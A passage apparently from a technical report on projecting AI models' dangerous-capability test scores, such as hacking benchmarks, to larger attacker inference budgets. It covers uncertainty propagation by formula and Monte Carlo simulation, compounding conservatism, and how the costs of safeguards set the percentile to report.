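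For a dangerous-capability test, a curve for the test itself is the best choice if at least three or four related models score well above zero. Otherwise, an observational law or a composite index is next best. The time-horizon trend is better for explaining a result than for producing one.

### Scores near 0% or 100%

If a model's success rate is p in n independent runs, the standard error of its log-odds is about 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)). Dividing this by a gives the standard error of its position on the curve. With 100 runs and a = 1, that second error is 0.2 orders of magnitude for a model that solves half the tasks. For a model that solves 2% or 98% of them, it is 0.71 orders of magnitude. That is a factor of five in effective compute, nearly as large as the eightfold margin.

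A score of zero gives only an upper limit on a model's success rate. If a model fails all 100 runs, the true rate could be 3%, or one in a billion. Faulty tasks distort scores near the top of the scale. If 5% of the tasks are impossible because of mistakes in the test, a model that solves 94% overall has solved 99% of the rest. Its true log-odds are then 4.5 rather than 2.8, and at a = 1 its estimated position is too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

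Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%. An evaluator could apply a similar rule by using easier or harder tasks of the same kind to place the model.

Evaluators can also make the same tasks easier. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words hidden, and varied how much they revealed. With half the words visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7% on GSM8K. They then fitted a single formula relating scores to compute and hint level, and used it to predict scores with no hint. Across several model families and three benchmarks, this reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. Another kind of hint, which blends in a stronger model's word choices, let them predict the largest Delphi model's score to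 within 3 points from models with a thousandth of its compute.

Designers of hacking challenges usually have a reference solution, so evaluators could try this now. But Van Adrichem and colleagues used mathematics and expert questions, and only suggest that hints might work for long agent tasks.

### Does the detour through training compute cancel out?

There is a serious objection to this third step. The exchange rate is γ = b/a, where b is the inference slope, so the projected gain in log-odds is

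a × m = a × (b/a) × min(r, s) = b × min(r, s).

The result does not depend on the capability slope. In the invented example, an evaluator who had measured b = 0.69 would get the same 51% without drawing a capability curve. This holds for log-odds and for any other score that depends only on the sum of a × log₁₀(training compute) and b × log₁₀(inference compute). *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), for instance, has simulations in which accuracy itself rises linearly with the logarithm of each.

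The objection is correct for an evaluator who has measured b on the tested model over the relevant range of budgets. That evaluator should use b directly, because going through γ and a can only add error. Krajewski and colleagues similarly found that predicting scores directly extrapolated better than the usual two-stage method, which first predicts an intermediate measure, such as a model's prediction error, and then converts it into a score. The two-stage method did worse because errors compounded across the stages. Errors also compound here if γ comes from one set of models and a from another.

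Often, though, nobody has measured b. The evaluator may have had access for only a few days, or money only for short runs, while scores for older models at the same limit already exist. The evaluator then knows a, and can take γ from published work and use a × γ in place of b.

This is safer than borrowing b. If a test's tasks are all about equally hard, its curve is steep for both extra training and extra inference, and dividing one slope by the other removes that effect. By Epoch AI's figures, the same gain in capability moves the log-odds 2.6 times as far on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML, so a value of b measured on one would be badly wrong for the other even if γ were identical.

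The borrowed γ can still be wrong, as the wide spread in the gpt-oss results showed, and it may change as models improve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from extra inference than older ones, so an exchange rate from older models may be too low. Krajewski and colleagues saw a similar pattern on HumanEval, a programming test, where better-trained models gained more from extra attempts. They fitted

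log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k,

where k is the number of attempts and β is unrelated to METR's. The formula predicted held-out results with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. It implies an exchange rate of (β + δ log C)/(α + δ log k), which varies with both budgets unless δ is zero.

Even a rough estimate of b, which the evaluator might get by simulating lower limits on existing transcripts, is worth comparing with a × γ. If b is 0.5 in the invented example, rather than the 0.69 implied by the borrowed exchange rate, the projection falls from 51% to 45% and the evaluator has reason to doubt γ.

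Converting to effective compute also helps when stronger models have already taken the test. For an open-weight model some way behind the frontier, every point on its inference-scaling curve above the evaluator's cap is an extrapolation. But models with ten times its effective compute may already have scores, so the evaluator can interpolate between measured points on the capability curve. This still relies on γ, and it doesn't work for a frontier model, because no model with more effective compute has been scored.

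Some decisions depend on the margin rather than a score. A developer may want to know whether an attacker's extra budget is equivalent to more than the 4-fold increase in effective compute that triggers a policy, or whether an attacker can already make today's model perform as well as the next one will on an ordinary budget. The evaluator can answer these questions after the second step, without a capability curve.

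### Thresholds that need several skills at once

A model's overall capability can change abruptly even when each of its skills improves smoothly. The attack on AISI's simulated network The Last Ones has 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues describe as grouped into nine milestones, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. Suppose a model reaches each milestone independently with probability p, so the whole attack succeeds with probability p⁹. The table applies a margin of 0.91 with a = 1, first to each milestone and then, for comparison, to the success rate of the whole attack.

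| Each milestone, before and after | Whole attack before | Whole attack after, from the milestones | Whole attack after, from its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 71% | 0.2% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 80% → 91% | 13% | 42% | 28% |
| 95% → 98% | 63% | 83% | 81% |

At the low end, applying a single-skill slope to the whole attack makes the projection ten times too small. If an attack has n independent milestones, each with success probability p, its log-odds rise n(1 − p)/(1 − pⁿ) times as fast as each milestone's. For nine milestones, this ratio is 4.5 at p = 50% but only 1.2 at p = 95%. A slope measured on whole attacks by weak models would therefore be too steep for strong ones.

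*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) found this kind of sudden rise in image generators that had to combine several simple abilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies probabilities in the same way when an attacker needs several techniques to succeed. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) assumes a scaling law and derives the rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine at similar performance. By that rule, a margin of 0.91 would take a model from combining four skills to seven or eight.

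*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) measured very low success rates much more finely than usual and still found abilities that grew faster with scale than its scaling law predicted, so coarse measurement does not explain every abrupt rise.

Real milestones aren't equally hard or independent, either. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model always fails one milestone, the whole attack fails even if the model passes all the others, and an average over milestones hides this. Before combining projections for separate milestones, the evaluator should start some runs partway through the attack to measure each milestone given that the earlier ones are complete. A model stuck at a single milestone scores zero on the whole attack,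 so a zero on the whole attack is weak evidence that the model is far from the threshold.

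## Carrying uncertainty through the three steps

The evaluator has to guess the attacker's budget, and the exchange rate and the capability curve also have errors. The hypothetical case below shows how these errors combine. An evaluator lets a model use 2.5 million tokens on each task in a set of hacking challenges, and the model solves 20% of them. The median attacker would use 50 million tokens per task, 20 times as many. The developer's threshold is solving 50% of the tasks.

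| Input | Central value | Standard deviation | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ratio, r | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.48 to 2.12 (3 to 133 times the evaluator's budget) |
| Exchange rate, γ | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Capability slope, a | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.51 to 1.49 |
| Curve error, ε | 0 | 0.4 | −0.66 to 0.66 |

The curve error is the difference, in log-odds, between the projected score and the score the model would actually get. All four inputs are normally distributed and, for now, independent. The range for γ is much narrower than the 0.18 to 2.8 suggested earlier for an untested domain, so this evaluator must have measured γ on its own tests. To begin with, we assume the model can use any amount of extra inference.

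At the central values, the margin is m = 0.70 × 1.30 = 0.91 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 8. A score of 20% corresponds to log-odds of −1.39. Adding 1.0 × 0.91 gives −0.48, which is a projected success rate of 38%.

### The variance of a product

The variances of independent quantities add up when the quantities are added, but the margin is a product. If X and Y are independent, with means μ and standard deviations σ, then

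Var(XY) = μ_X²σ_Y² + μ_Y²σ_X² + σ_X²σ_Y².

For the margin, this gives

Var(γr) = 0.70² × 0.50² + 1.30² × 0.15² + 0.15² × 0.50²
= 0.1225 + 0.0380 + 0.0056 = 0.166.

The first term is the variance that would remain if the evaluator knew γ exactly. It comes from the budget ratio and makes up 74% of the total variance in the margin. The second term comes from γ and makes up 23%. The last 3% comes from the product of the two errors.

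The standard deviation of m is √0.166 ≈ 0.41. If m is roughly normal, its 90% range is 0.91 ± 1.645 × 0.41, or 0.24 to 1.58. As a multiplier, the margin is about 8, with a 90% range of 1.7 to 38.

The third step multiplies by another uncertain quantity, a. Goodman (1961), in *A Note on the Exact Variance of Products*, extended the formula to any number of independent quantities after readers of an earlier paper asked for it, and Kurdi and Nadarajah (2025), in *Variance of the Product of n Random Variables*, derived it again. Goodman's version is the easier one to use here:

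Var(X₁X₂…X_K) = (μ₁μ₂…μ_K)² × [(1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²)…(1 + c_K²) − 1],

where each c is a standard deviation divided by its mean. The values of c² are 0.148 for r, 0.046 for γ and 0.09 for a. The gain in log-odds, a × γ × r, then has variance

0.91² × (1.148 × 1.046 × 1.09 − 1) = 0.256.

The curve error is added to this gain rather than multiplied by it, so its variance, 0.4² = 0.16, adds to the gain's variance. The total variance is 0.416, which gives the projected log-odds a standard deviation of 0.645. The 90% range is −0.48 ± 1.06, which corresponds to success rates of 18% to 64%. The 50% threshold is at a log-odds of zero, 0.48/0.645 = 0.74 standard deviations above the projection, so the chance of exceeding it is about 23%.

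This model looked comfortably below the threshold on the evaluator's budget. The central projection for the attacker's budget is still 12 points below the threshold, but there is almost a one-in-four chance that the model is above the threshold on that budget.

The variances are exact for independent inputs with any distribution. The ranges and the 23% are less reliable because they assume that the results are normal, and a product of normal quantities is not quite normal.

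### The same calculation by simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation avoids that assumption. It draws every input at random many times, runs the whole calculation on each set of draws, and counts the results. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which writes the international guides to measurement uncertainty, set out a general procedure in JCGM (2008). For the worked case, it looks like this:

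1. Choose the number of draws, say 100,000.
2. For each draw, pick values of r, γ, a and ε from their distributions.
3. Calculate m = γ × min(r, s), leaving out s if there is no cap.
4. Calculate L = −1.39 + a × m + ε and convert it into a success rate, 1/(1 + e^(−L)).
5. Sort the results and read off the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of m and of the success rate. Count the share of draws with a success rate above 50%.

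Without a cap, the results differ slightly from those of the formula.

| | Formula with normal approximation | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, median | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Margin, 90% range | 1.7 to 38 | 2.0 to 43 |
| Projected success, median | 38% | 37% |
| Projected success, 90% range | 18% to 64% | 19% to 66% |
| Chance of exceeding 50% | 23% | 21% to 22% |

The difference arises because r and γ are multiplied. When both are high, each magnifies the other's effect, but when both are low, the product can't fall far below zero, so the distribution has a longer tail on the high side. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, so the formula is good enough for this case. JCGM recommends giving a standard deviation to only one or two significant digits, and at that precision both methods give a margin of about 8, with a range of roughly 2 to 40.

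The evaluator should report the median multiplier rather than the average. The average of 10^m over the draws is about 14, nearly twice the median, because a few draws have very large margins. Percentiles, unlike averages, can also be converted directly from logarithms to multipliers and from log-odds to success rates.

With 1,000 draws, chance would move the estimated probability of exceeding the threshold by about 1.3 percentage points either way, and with 100,000 draws by about 0.13. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the same method to assess risks from pollution. Its *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) recommends using more draws than seem necessary, repeating the simulation with different random numbers, and recording the seeds so that others can reproduce it. It also recommends reporting the point estimate alongside the distribution and marking where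 it falls. Here the point estimate of 38% is at about the 53rd percentile of the simulated results.

More draws reduce sampling error, but they don't correct errors in the inputs, such as a wrong range for the attacker's budget.

### When the formula is not enough

JCGM recommends simulation when a linear approximation to the calculation is poor or the result is far from normally distributed. A cap on useful inference causes the first problem, because min(r, s) has a kink at r = s. Simulation still works there because it requires only a continuous function, not the smooth one that the standard formulas for combining errors need.

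Suppose the model in the worked case stops improving beyond ten times the evaluator's budget, so s = 1. The attacker's budget exceeds this cap in 73% of draws, and in those draws the margin depends only on γ. The median margin falls to about 4.5, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 8.4. The upper end of the range falls about fivefold, but the lower end barely moves because it comes mostly from draws in which the attacker's budget is below the cap.

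Putting the central values into the capped formula would give 10^(0.7 × 1) = 5.0 instead of 4.5. The central r is above the cap, so this shortcut leaves out the quarter of attackers who can't afford to reach it. With the other inputs unchanged, the projected success rate is then about 32% (90% range 18% to 51%), and the chance of exceeding the threshold drops from 23% to about 6%. An evaluator who is unsure of s should draw it at random as well.

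A cap can also make percentiles useless. If the evaluator knew γ exactly, 73% of draws would give the same margin, so every percentile from the 27th up would be identical. In that case, it is clearer to report the capped margin and the probability that an attacker reaches it.

Mixtures of attackers, such as the harm-weighted mixture from the section on budgets, cause the second problem. The 95th percentile of R is about 14,000 in that mixture, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would put it at about 8,000. The normal distribution also puts many more attackers below the evaluator's budget than the mixture does.

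Not every evaluation needs a simulation. EPA suggests starting with a simple calculation that is known to overestimate the risk, and stopping there if the result is clearly below the level of concern. An evaluator could start by calculating the margin for the richest plausible attacker. If even that attacker stays well below the threshold, a careful distribution for r won't change the decision.

### Inputs that move together

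The calculation so far has treated the errors in the inputs as independent. EPA's *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments* lists ignoring correlations as an important limitation of the method, because it can bias the result. Several inputs to this correction have a common origin, so their errors may be correlated.

The clearest example is γ and a when they come from the same fit. Because γ = b/a, a random error that makes a too high but doesn't affect b makes γ too low, and the two errors partly cancel in the product a × γ. Treating γ and a as independent ignores this cancellation and exaggerates the spread of the projected score. The margin isn't affected because it doesn't use a.

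For two normal quantities with covariance c (their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations), Kurdi and Nadarajah's general formula becomes

Var(XY) = μ_X²σ_Y² + μ_Y²σ_X² + σ_X²σ_Y² + 2μ_Xμ_Y c + c².

The mean of the product also changes, from μ_Xμ_Y to μ_Xμ_Y + c. With a correlation of −0.5 between γ and a, c is −0.0225, and the variance of a × γ falls from 0.069 to 0.038. The table shows the effect on the worked case without a cap, using the normal approximation.

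| Correlation between γ and a | Projected success | 90% range | Chance of exceeding 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 18% to 64% | 23% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 19% to 61% | 20% |
| −0.8 | 37% | 19% to 60% | 17% |

The effect is modest because the cancellation doesn't involve r or the curve error, but it is still easy to handle correctly. JCGM notes that analysts can sometimes remove a dependence by rewriting the inputs in terms of more fundamental ones. Here, those are the pairs of a and b from the random resamples described earlier. Calculating γ from each pair accounts for the correlation without anyone having to guess its value.

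The resamples may show a weaker correlation than expected. A resample that happens to contain tasks of similar difficulty makes both slopes steeper, so a and b rise together and γ hardly changes. If γ comes from published work on other models and a comes from the evaluator's own tests, the evaluator can reasonably treat them as independent.

The attacker's budget and the exchange rate are also related, because an attacker with a larger budget uses more of it where the curve is flat. Jones found that a Hex player's rating followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, so the last increases in search raised the rating less than those in the middle. If the simulation draws r and γ separately, some draws will combine a very large attacker budget with an exchange rate measured over a small increase in budget.

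To avoid this, the evaluator can sample the whole curve instead of a single γ. In the earlier example, γ started at 0.7 and halved with each order of magnitude of extra inference. The next table compares that declining γ with a constant γ of 0.7, varying only the attacker's budget.

| Attacker's budget | Margin with constant γ | Margin with falling γ |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (3 times the evaluator's) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
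| Median (20 times) | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| 95th percentile (133 times) | 31 | 12 |

The falling rate, like a cap, mostly affects attackers with large budgets. It is probably more realistic, since few curves flatten abruptly, but it needs measurements at several budgets.

Dependence can also widen the range. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to improve faster with extra tokens once they began to succeed. On FrontierMath, the newer models also generally kept improving up to larger budgets. A model with a high exchange rate may therefore have a long usable span too. If an evaluator draws the two values separately from a mixed group of older models, the simulation will contain too few models with both a high rate and a long span, the models for which a low-budget test is most misleading.

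When there isn't enough data to estimate a correlation, EPA advises trying a range of assumed values and reporting how much the answer changes. EPA considers this particularly important when the upper end of the distribution matters, as it does here.

### Sampling error in the original score

The worked case has treated the measured 20% as exact. The earlier formula for the standard error of the log-odds assumes independent runs, but repeated runs on the same task aren't, because a model that solves a task once is likely to solve it again.

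If all 355 runs in McFadyen and colleagues' hacking suite (five on each of 71 tasks) were independent, a score of 20% would have a standard error of 0.13 in log-odds. If the model always got the same result on a given task, the repeats would add no information, and the standard error would be 0.30. For cases in between, the effective number of runs is

n = (tasks × k) / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task. With ρ = 0.5, the 355 runs are worth 118 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.23.

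Taking the worst case, 0.30, raises the total variance from 0.416 to 0.504. The 90% range for projected success widens from 18–64% to 16–67%, and the chance of exceeding the threshold rises from 23% to 25%. For a suite of this size, sampling error therefore adds little to the other uncertainties. In the simulation, the evaluator draws the starting log-odds from a normal distribution around −1.39 instead of fixing it.

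On a small suite such as McFadyen and colleagues' 12 FrontierMath problems, a score of 20% would have a standard error of 0.72 if every repeat gave identical results. The corresponding variance, 0.52, exceeds the combined variance of all the other inputs in the worked case.

The right standard error depends on what the threshold refers to. If it refers to half of these particular 71 tasks, only the variation between runs counts, because the choice of tasks isn't a source of error. If the tasks are a sample of hacking tasks in general, the evaluator needs the larger standard error, because a different 71 would have given a different score. Most thresholds describe a real-world ability, so the second reading is usually right.

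### Differences between attackers and ignorance about the curve

The 23% chance of exceeding the threshold combines real differences among attackers' budgets, which EPA calls variability, with the evaluator's ignorance of which curve is correct, which EPA calls uncertainty. Further study can reduce the uncertainty but not the variability, which it can only describe better.

Suppose the standard deviation of 0.50 for r combines 0.4 for differences between attackers and 0.3 for uncertainty about the typical attacker (0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5²). With everything else at its central value, an attacker needs r = 1.39/0.7 = 1.98 to succeed on half the tasks. That is about 96 times the evaluator's budget, and about 4% of attackers have that much.

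If the curve is too low by one standard deviation, 0.4, an attacker needs only about 26 times the evaluator's budget, and 39% of attackers have that much. If the curve is too high by the same amount, only 0.1% of attackers have enough budget. The 23% is roughly an average over all such possibilities and doesn't show how much they vary. An error in the curve affects every attacker at once, so it doesn't average out over many attackers.

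A two-dimensional Monte Carlo simulation separates the evaluator's uncertainty from the variation among attackers. An outer loop draws values for the quantities the evaluator doesn't know, such as γ, a, ε and the typical attacker's budget. For each draw, an inner loop samples many individual attackers and calculates the share who exceed the threshold. The evaluator can then report a central estimate of this share and a range around it.

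The choice of method can greatly affect the result. Simon (1999), in *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond*, applied four probabilistic methods, including one-dimensional simulation and two versions of two-dimensional simulation, to data from one contaminated site in the United States. The high-end risk estimates ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.3 × 10⁻³, a factor of about 16. The method that gave the lowest estimate also tracked how contamination changed over time, so part of the difference came from modelling the site differently.

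The choice of formula for the curve adds uncertainty. In the previous section, two formulas fitted to the same three models gave projections of 51% and 43%, a difference of about 0.33 in log-odds. If a second formula gave a projection lower by that amount in the worked case, the central estimate would fall from 38% to 31%, and the chance of exceeding the threshold would fall from 23% to 11%. The curve error ε doesn't cover this uncertainty, because it describes scatter around one chosen formula.

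Without evidence for how to weight the two formulas, it is better to publish both results, 23% and 11%, and explain which formula seems more plausible than to weight them equally and report 17%. A reader who later learns that one formula extrapolates badly can then discard its result. EPA similarly recommends running plausible alternative models to see whether they change the middle and the tails of the output distribution.

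The simulated success rates can also feed into a larger risk estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents nine risk models that take hacking benchmark scores as input. Human experts and language models simulating experts estimated how those scores affect the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the harm they cause, and a Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. An evaluator with such a model could enter the distribution of projected scores instead of a single score measured at a small budget. The score projection and the risk model would have to use the same attacker budgets, or the combined estimate could assume a rich attacker when projecting the score and a poor one when counting attackers.

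### Which input matters most

The answer depends on whether the evaluator reports a margin or a projected score. The next table covers the worked case with independent inputs, no cap and no sampling error. Its last column shows how much the 90% range for projected success, originally 18% to 64%, would narrow if the evaluator knew that one input equaled its central value.

| Input | Share of variance in the margin | Share of variance in the projected log-odds | Range for success if known exactly |
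|---|---|---|---|
| Curve error, ε | – | 38% | 21% to 59% |
| Budget ratio, r | 74% | 29% | 21% to 60% |
| Capability slope, a | – | 18% | 20% to 61% |
| Exchange rate, γ | 23% | 9% | 19% to 63% |
| Errors multiplying each other | 3% | 5% | – |

The budget ratio has the largest effect on the margin, but the curve error contributes more to the uncertainty in the score. Knowing any single input would not narrow the score's range by much, but knowing both r and the curve error would narrow it to 26–52%.

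A cap changes the ranking. With s = 1, the budget ratio's share of the variance in the projected log-odds falls from 29% to 7%, and the curve error's share rises to 67%. An evaluator who finds that a model's curve flattens early can stop refining the estimate of the attacker's wealth and work on the capability curve instead.

If the evaluator hasn't measured γ and uses the wide lognormal distribution suggested earlier for an untested domain, γ accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the margin and r for only about a tenth. The 95th percentile of the uncapped margin rises from 43 to roughly 8,000. A margin that large has no practical meaning and is a sign that the evaluator needs to measure γ, or at least find a cap, before doing anything else.

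Using an average from other models may not solve this. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on FrontierMath, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved the score by 11.7 percentage points on average, with a spread of 11.0 points across the models. That spread is almost as large as the average, whereas the worked case assumes that the evaluator knows γ to within about 21%.

The uncertainty in r is the only one a developer can remove without running tests. If the threshold states the attacker's budget, for example 50 million tokens per task, then r is exactly 1.30. In the worked case, the chance of exceeding the threshold then falls from 23% to 18% and no longer depends on a guess about how much money attackers have.

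## Choosing a conservative or a central estimate

A developer deciding on safeguards may want a single projected score. In the hypothetical case above, an evaluator could justify reporting 38%, 64% or 91%, depending on how cautious they want to be. The developer's threshold is 50%, so the evaluator's choice can determine the developer's decision.

A central estimate is the median of the combined result, so the true value is as likely to be above it as below it. In the hypothetical case, the median is about 38%. A conservative estimate is a stated upper percentile, usually the 95th, which is 64% here. A worst case is a value that no credible combination of inputs would exceed. Normal distributions have no upper limit, so the hypothetical case has no worst case unless the evaluator picks a maximum for each input, and the worst case then depends entirely on those maximums.

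Practitioners use these terms more loosely. Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for the UK nuclear industry, notes that "best estimate" could mean the mean, the median or the mode. The guide prefers the mean, because the mean of a skewed distribution rises as the uncertainty grows. The median is still more convenient here, for the reasons given in the previous section, but the evaluator has to report an upper percentile with it so that readers can see the long upper tail.

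### A 95th percentile at every step

An evaluator who wants a 95th-percentile result might use the 95th percentile of every input. In the hypothetical case, the attacker has 133 times the evaluator's budget, the exchange rate is 0.95, the capability slope is 1.49, and the curve error adds 0.66 to the log-odds.

| | Central value of every input | 95th percentile of the combined result | 95th percentile of every input |
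|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 8 | About 40 | About 100 |
| Projected success | 38% | 64% | 91% |

If the four inputs are independent, the chance that all of them are this high is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. Other combinations, such as an even richer attacker with a smaller curve error, can also push the score above 91%. In total, only about one draw in 2,000 exceeds 91%, so 91% is roughly the 99.95th percentile of the projected score, even though no input was above its 95th.

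The choice of estimate changes the score that would trigger an alarm. With central values, a model that solves 29% of the tasks on the evaluator's budget is projected to reach the 50% threshold. With the 95th percentile of the combined result, the score needed falls to 12%, and with the 95th percentile of every input it falls to 2.5%.

### Compounding conservatism in other fields

Risk analysts have known about this problem for decades. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, also called it "creeping safety" and proposed calculating its size instead of relying on striking examples. If n independent, equally uncertain lognormal inputs are each set z standard deviations above their medians on the logarithmic scale, their product is z√n standard deviations above its own median. The 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so two inputs at that level put the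 product at its 99th percentile, three at its 99.8th and four at its 99.95th.

Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared two measures of the effect. One divides the stacked result by the true result at the same percentile, and the other finds the stacked result's actual percentile. In the hypothetical case, the stacked margin of about 100 is 2.4 times the simulated 95th percentile and is at about the 99th percentile.

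Cullen applied the measures to simple products and five published simulations, and found that conservatism compounded dramatically in some cases and much less in others. The amount of compounding varies here too. If the model can't use more than ten times the evaluator's budget, stacking gives a margin of 8.8, while the true 95th percentile is 8.4. The cap removes nearly all of the compounding because an attacker at the 95th percentile gets no more benefit than one at the 50th.

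The dispute was partly about the US Superfund programme, which cleans up contaminated land. EPA had decided that the cancer risk remaining after a clean-up should not exceed its goal for more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed. In *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, Burmaster and Harris (1993) argued that EPA's guidance combined so many cautious assumptions that it went far beyond that standard, overriding the agency's policy decision about how much protection to require. Analysts increasingly used Monte Carlo simulation, which lets them choose the percentile of the result directly.

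For calculations that multiply several inputs, the nuclear guide recommends using conservative values, at about the 95th percentile, for typically two inputs and the mean for the rest. This shortcut works well for the score in the hypothetical case, where the six ways to choose two of the four inputs give projections between 61% and 70%, close to the 64% from the full calculation. It fails for the margin, which has only two uncertain inputs, so both are set to conservative values and the result is 100 again. An evaluator who can run a simulation doesn't need the shortcut, but it is a quick way to check somebody else's estimate.

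### Missed dangers and false alarms

The main argument for a conservative estimate is that missing a danger can do much more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard. A developer that publishes a model's weights because of a low projection can't recall the copies, but it can usually relax a safeguard later. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept precautions based on a crude metric like training compute, provided developers may remove them if they prove unnecessary.

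A well-made test is also more likely to miss something a model can do than to let it pass by luck. The budget correction already allows for short test runs, which are one of the main reasons for such misses. If the developer has also lowered its threshold to allow for short runs, the same shortfall counts twice. In the hypothetical case, lowering the threshold from 50% to 40% of tasks would raise the chance of crossing it from 23% to 45%.

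Unnecessary safeguards can also make people less safe. In the nuclear industry, an overcautious accident analysis can lead to extra inspections, which expose maintenance workers to more radiation, or can delay the removal of a hazard. Similarly, safeguards that block hacking requests may slow people trying to find and fix flaws in their own networks.

One argument for central estimates is that conservative ones cause false alarms. Suppose a model solves 3% of the tasks in the hypothetical case. Its central projection is 7%, and its chance of exceeding the threshold is about one in a thousand. Stacked percentiles would project 55% and trigger an alarm, as they would for almost any model that can solve a few of the tasks. People soon learn to ignore such a test. Safety Case Forum describes a site that overestimated the radiation from its fuel and installed an interlock to keep workers out of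 the area. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the dose rate was too low to trip the interlock. The guide warns that events like this can discredit the whole process.

A high rate of false alarms doesn't by itself show that a test is too cautious, though. If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth acting on a 1% chance of danger, even though 99 out of 100 alarms at that level will be false.

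Conservatism can also hide judgments. If one specialist raises the attacker's budget to be safe, another raises the exchange rate, and a third assumes a steep curve, nobody reading the final score can tell how much caution it contains. One nuclear operator routinely produced both worst-case and best-estimate figures, which for internal radiation doses differed by a factor of around 200. On review, the operator found that even its best estimates contained many conservative assumptions. Conservatism also distorts comparisons when it is applied unevenly. If the biology team uses cautious inputs and the hacking team uses central ones, biology will look more dangerous relative to hacking than it is.

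A central estimate can obscure as much as a conservative one. A report that gives only the central estimate of 38% omits the 23% chance of being above the threshold. People can also present an optimistic estimate as a realistic one. The guide describes a facility that had two fires in ten years. The safety case writer argued that staff had fixed the causes, and assumed a rate of one fire in 10,000 years from then on.

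Both kinds of error damage trust. *Conservatism & Uncertainty in Risk Assessment* (1992), a paper from the Massachusetts environmental agency, lists complaints that the agency's assessments were "not realistic" and its methods dogmatic. But an evaluator who clears a model that attackers then use to cause serious harm would probably lose more trust than one who raises several false alarms. These are reasons to keep the estimate of capability separate from the decision about how much risk to accept.

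### How costs determine the percentile

Let p be the chance that the model is above the threshold. If it is, safeguards avert an expected loss of B, after subtracting their own cost. If it isn't, they impose a needless cost of C. Safeguards are worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as C/B < p/(1 − p). At p = 23%, the right-hand side is 0.23/0.77 ≈ 0.3, so safeguards are worthwhile if their needless cost is below about 0.3 of the loss averted.

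Suppose that, for a model above the threshold, safeguards would cut the chance of an incident causing $1 billion of damage from 6% to 1%, averting an expected loss of $50 million. If the safeguards cost $10 million whether or not the model is above the threshold, B is $40 million and C is $10 million. C/B is then 0.25, which is below the limit, so the developer should adopt the safeguards even though the central projection is below the threshold. With the second curve formula from the previous section, p is 11%, the limit falls to 0.12, and the safeguards are no longer worthwhile.

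When a decision is this close, gathering more evidence first often makes sense. At p = 23%, adopting safeguards immediately has an expected needless cost of 0.77 × $10 million = $7.7 million, so a test that settled the question would be worth up to that much, minus the cost of any delay. The extended runs described earlier would cost about $27,000. They wouldn't settle the question completely, but even a slight reduction in uncertainty would justify their cost.

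Comparing any percentile with the threshold implies a ratio of B to C. The 95th percentile is above the threshold exactly when the chance of crossing is more than 5%, and acting on a 5% chance makes sense if B is at least 19 times C.

| Percentile compared with the threshold | Developer acts if the chance of crossing exceeds | Implied ratio of loss averted to needless cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50th (median) | 50% | 1 |
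| 77th | 23% | 3.3 |
| 90th | 10% | 9 |
| 95th | 5% | 19 |
| 99th | 1% | 99 |
| 99.95th (four stacked inputs) | 0.05% | About 2,000 |

A developer who relies on the median is therefore treating a missed danger as no worse than a false alarm, which is hard to defend for biological weapons. Missing a catastrophic danger could plausibly be 2,000 or more times as bad as a false alarm, so even an estimate from stacked percentiles isn't necessarily too cautious. But a developer who wants that much caution should choose the 99.95th percentile openly, because the percentile that stacking reaches changes with the number of inputs and their uncertainties.

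Extreme percentiles are also unreliable. The simulation gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a score above 91%, but the normal approximation gives about 1 in 100,000. The two methods agree well near the middle of the distribution, and differ 50-fold here only because the approximation ignores a slight skew. The uncertainty about the true shape of the distribution for attackers' budgets is much larger than that skew. If the stakes justify acting on a 1 in 2,000 chance, it's better to adopt safeguards that don't depend on the projection than to calculate the tail more precisely.

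The rule also treats the threshold as a sharp boundary, although a model that solves 49% of the tasks is hardly safer than one that solves 51%. Entering the whole distribution of scores into a risk model, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

### What rules and company frameworks require

The most detailed official wording on safety margins is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

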